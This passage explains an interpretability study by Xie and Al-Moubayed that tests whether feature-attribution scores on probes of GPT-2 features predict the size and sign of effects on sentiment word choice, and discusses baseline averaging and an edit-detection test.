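The attribution scores weakly predicted the size of an effect and did not predict its direction. On the probe with a hidden layer, the three attribution methods agreed with each other much better, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 between the sizes of their scores. Xie and Al-Moubayed rightly warn that agreement between methods is not evidence of faithfulness.

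The failure on direction may be due more to the averaging than to attribution. For the linear probe, a feature's score in one sentence is its weight times the difference between its activation and its average over 100 background sentences. The 2,000 test sentences came from the same dataset as the background sentences, so the average activations differ only by chance. Suppose a feature with a weight of 2 has an average activation of 0.30 in the test sentences. If its background average is 0.33, its averaged score is −0.06, but if the background average is 0.27, the score is +0.06. The sign is therefore close to random. The weights avoid this problem, and they did predict the direction.

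Scores for single sentences also avoid it, and they kept a little information about direction. When Xie and Al-Moubayed removed features that were active in a sentence, the average correlation between scores and signed effects was 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the other. These low figures don't measure the attribution methods alone, because the scores explain a probe while the effects come from GPT-2. The probe may rely on features that GPT-2 hardly uses to choose between "wonderful" and "awful".

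In a further test, Xie and Al-Moubayed added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence, or deleted the one emotional word from a sentence, and checked whether the scores picked out the features whose activation had changed. For added clauses, a changed feature outranked an unchanged one 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For deleted words, the figure was 52%. They suspect that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. The baseline may also contribute, since a deletion can switch a feature off, and if that feature is usually inactive, its new value is close to the average used as the baseline. Using the original sentence as the baseline would make such changes visible, but Xie and Al-Moubayed ruled this out because it would make the scores proportional to the changes they were supposed to detect.
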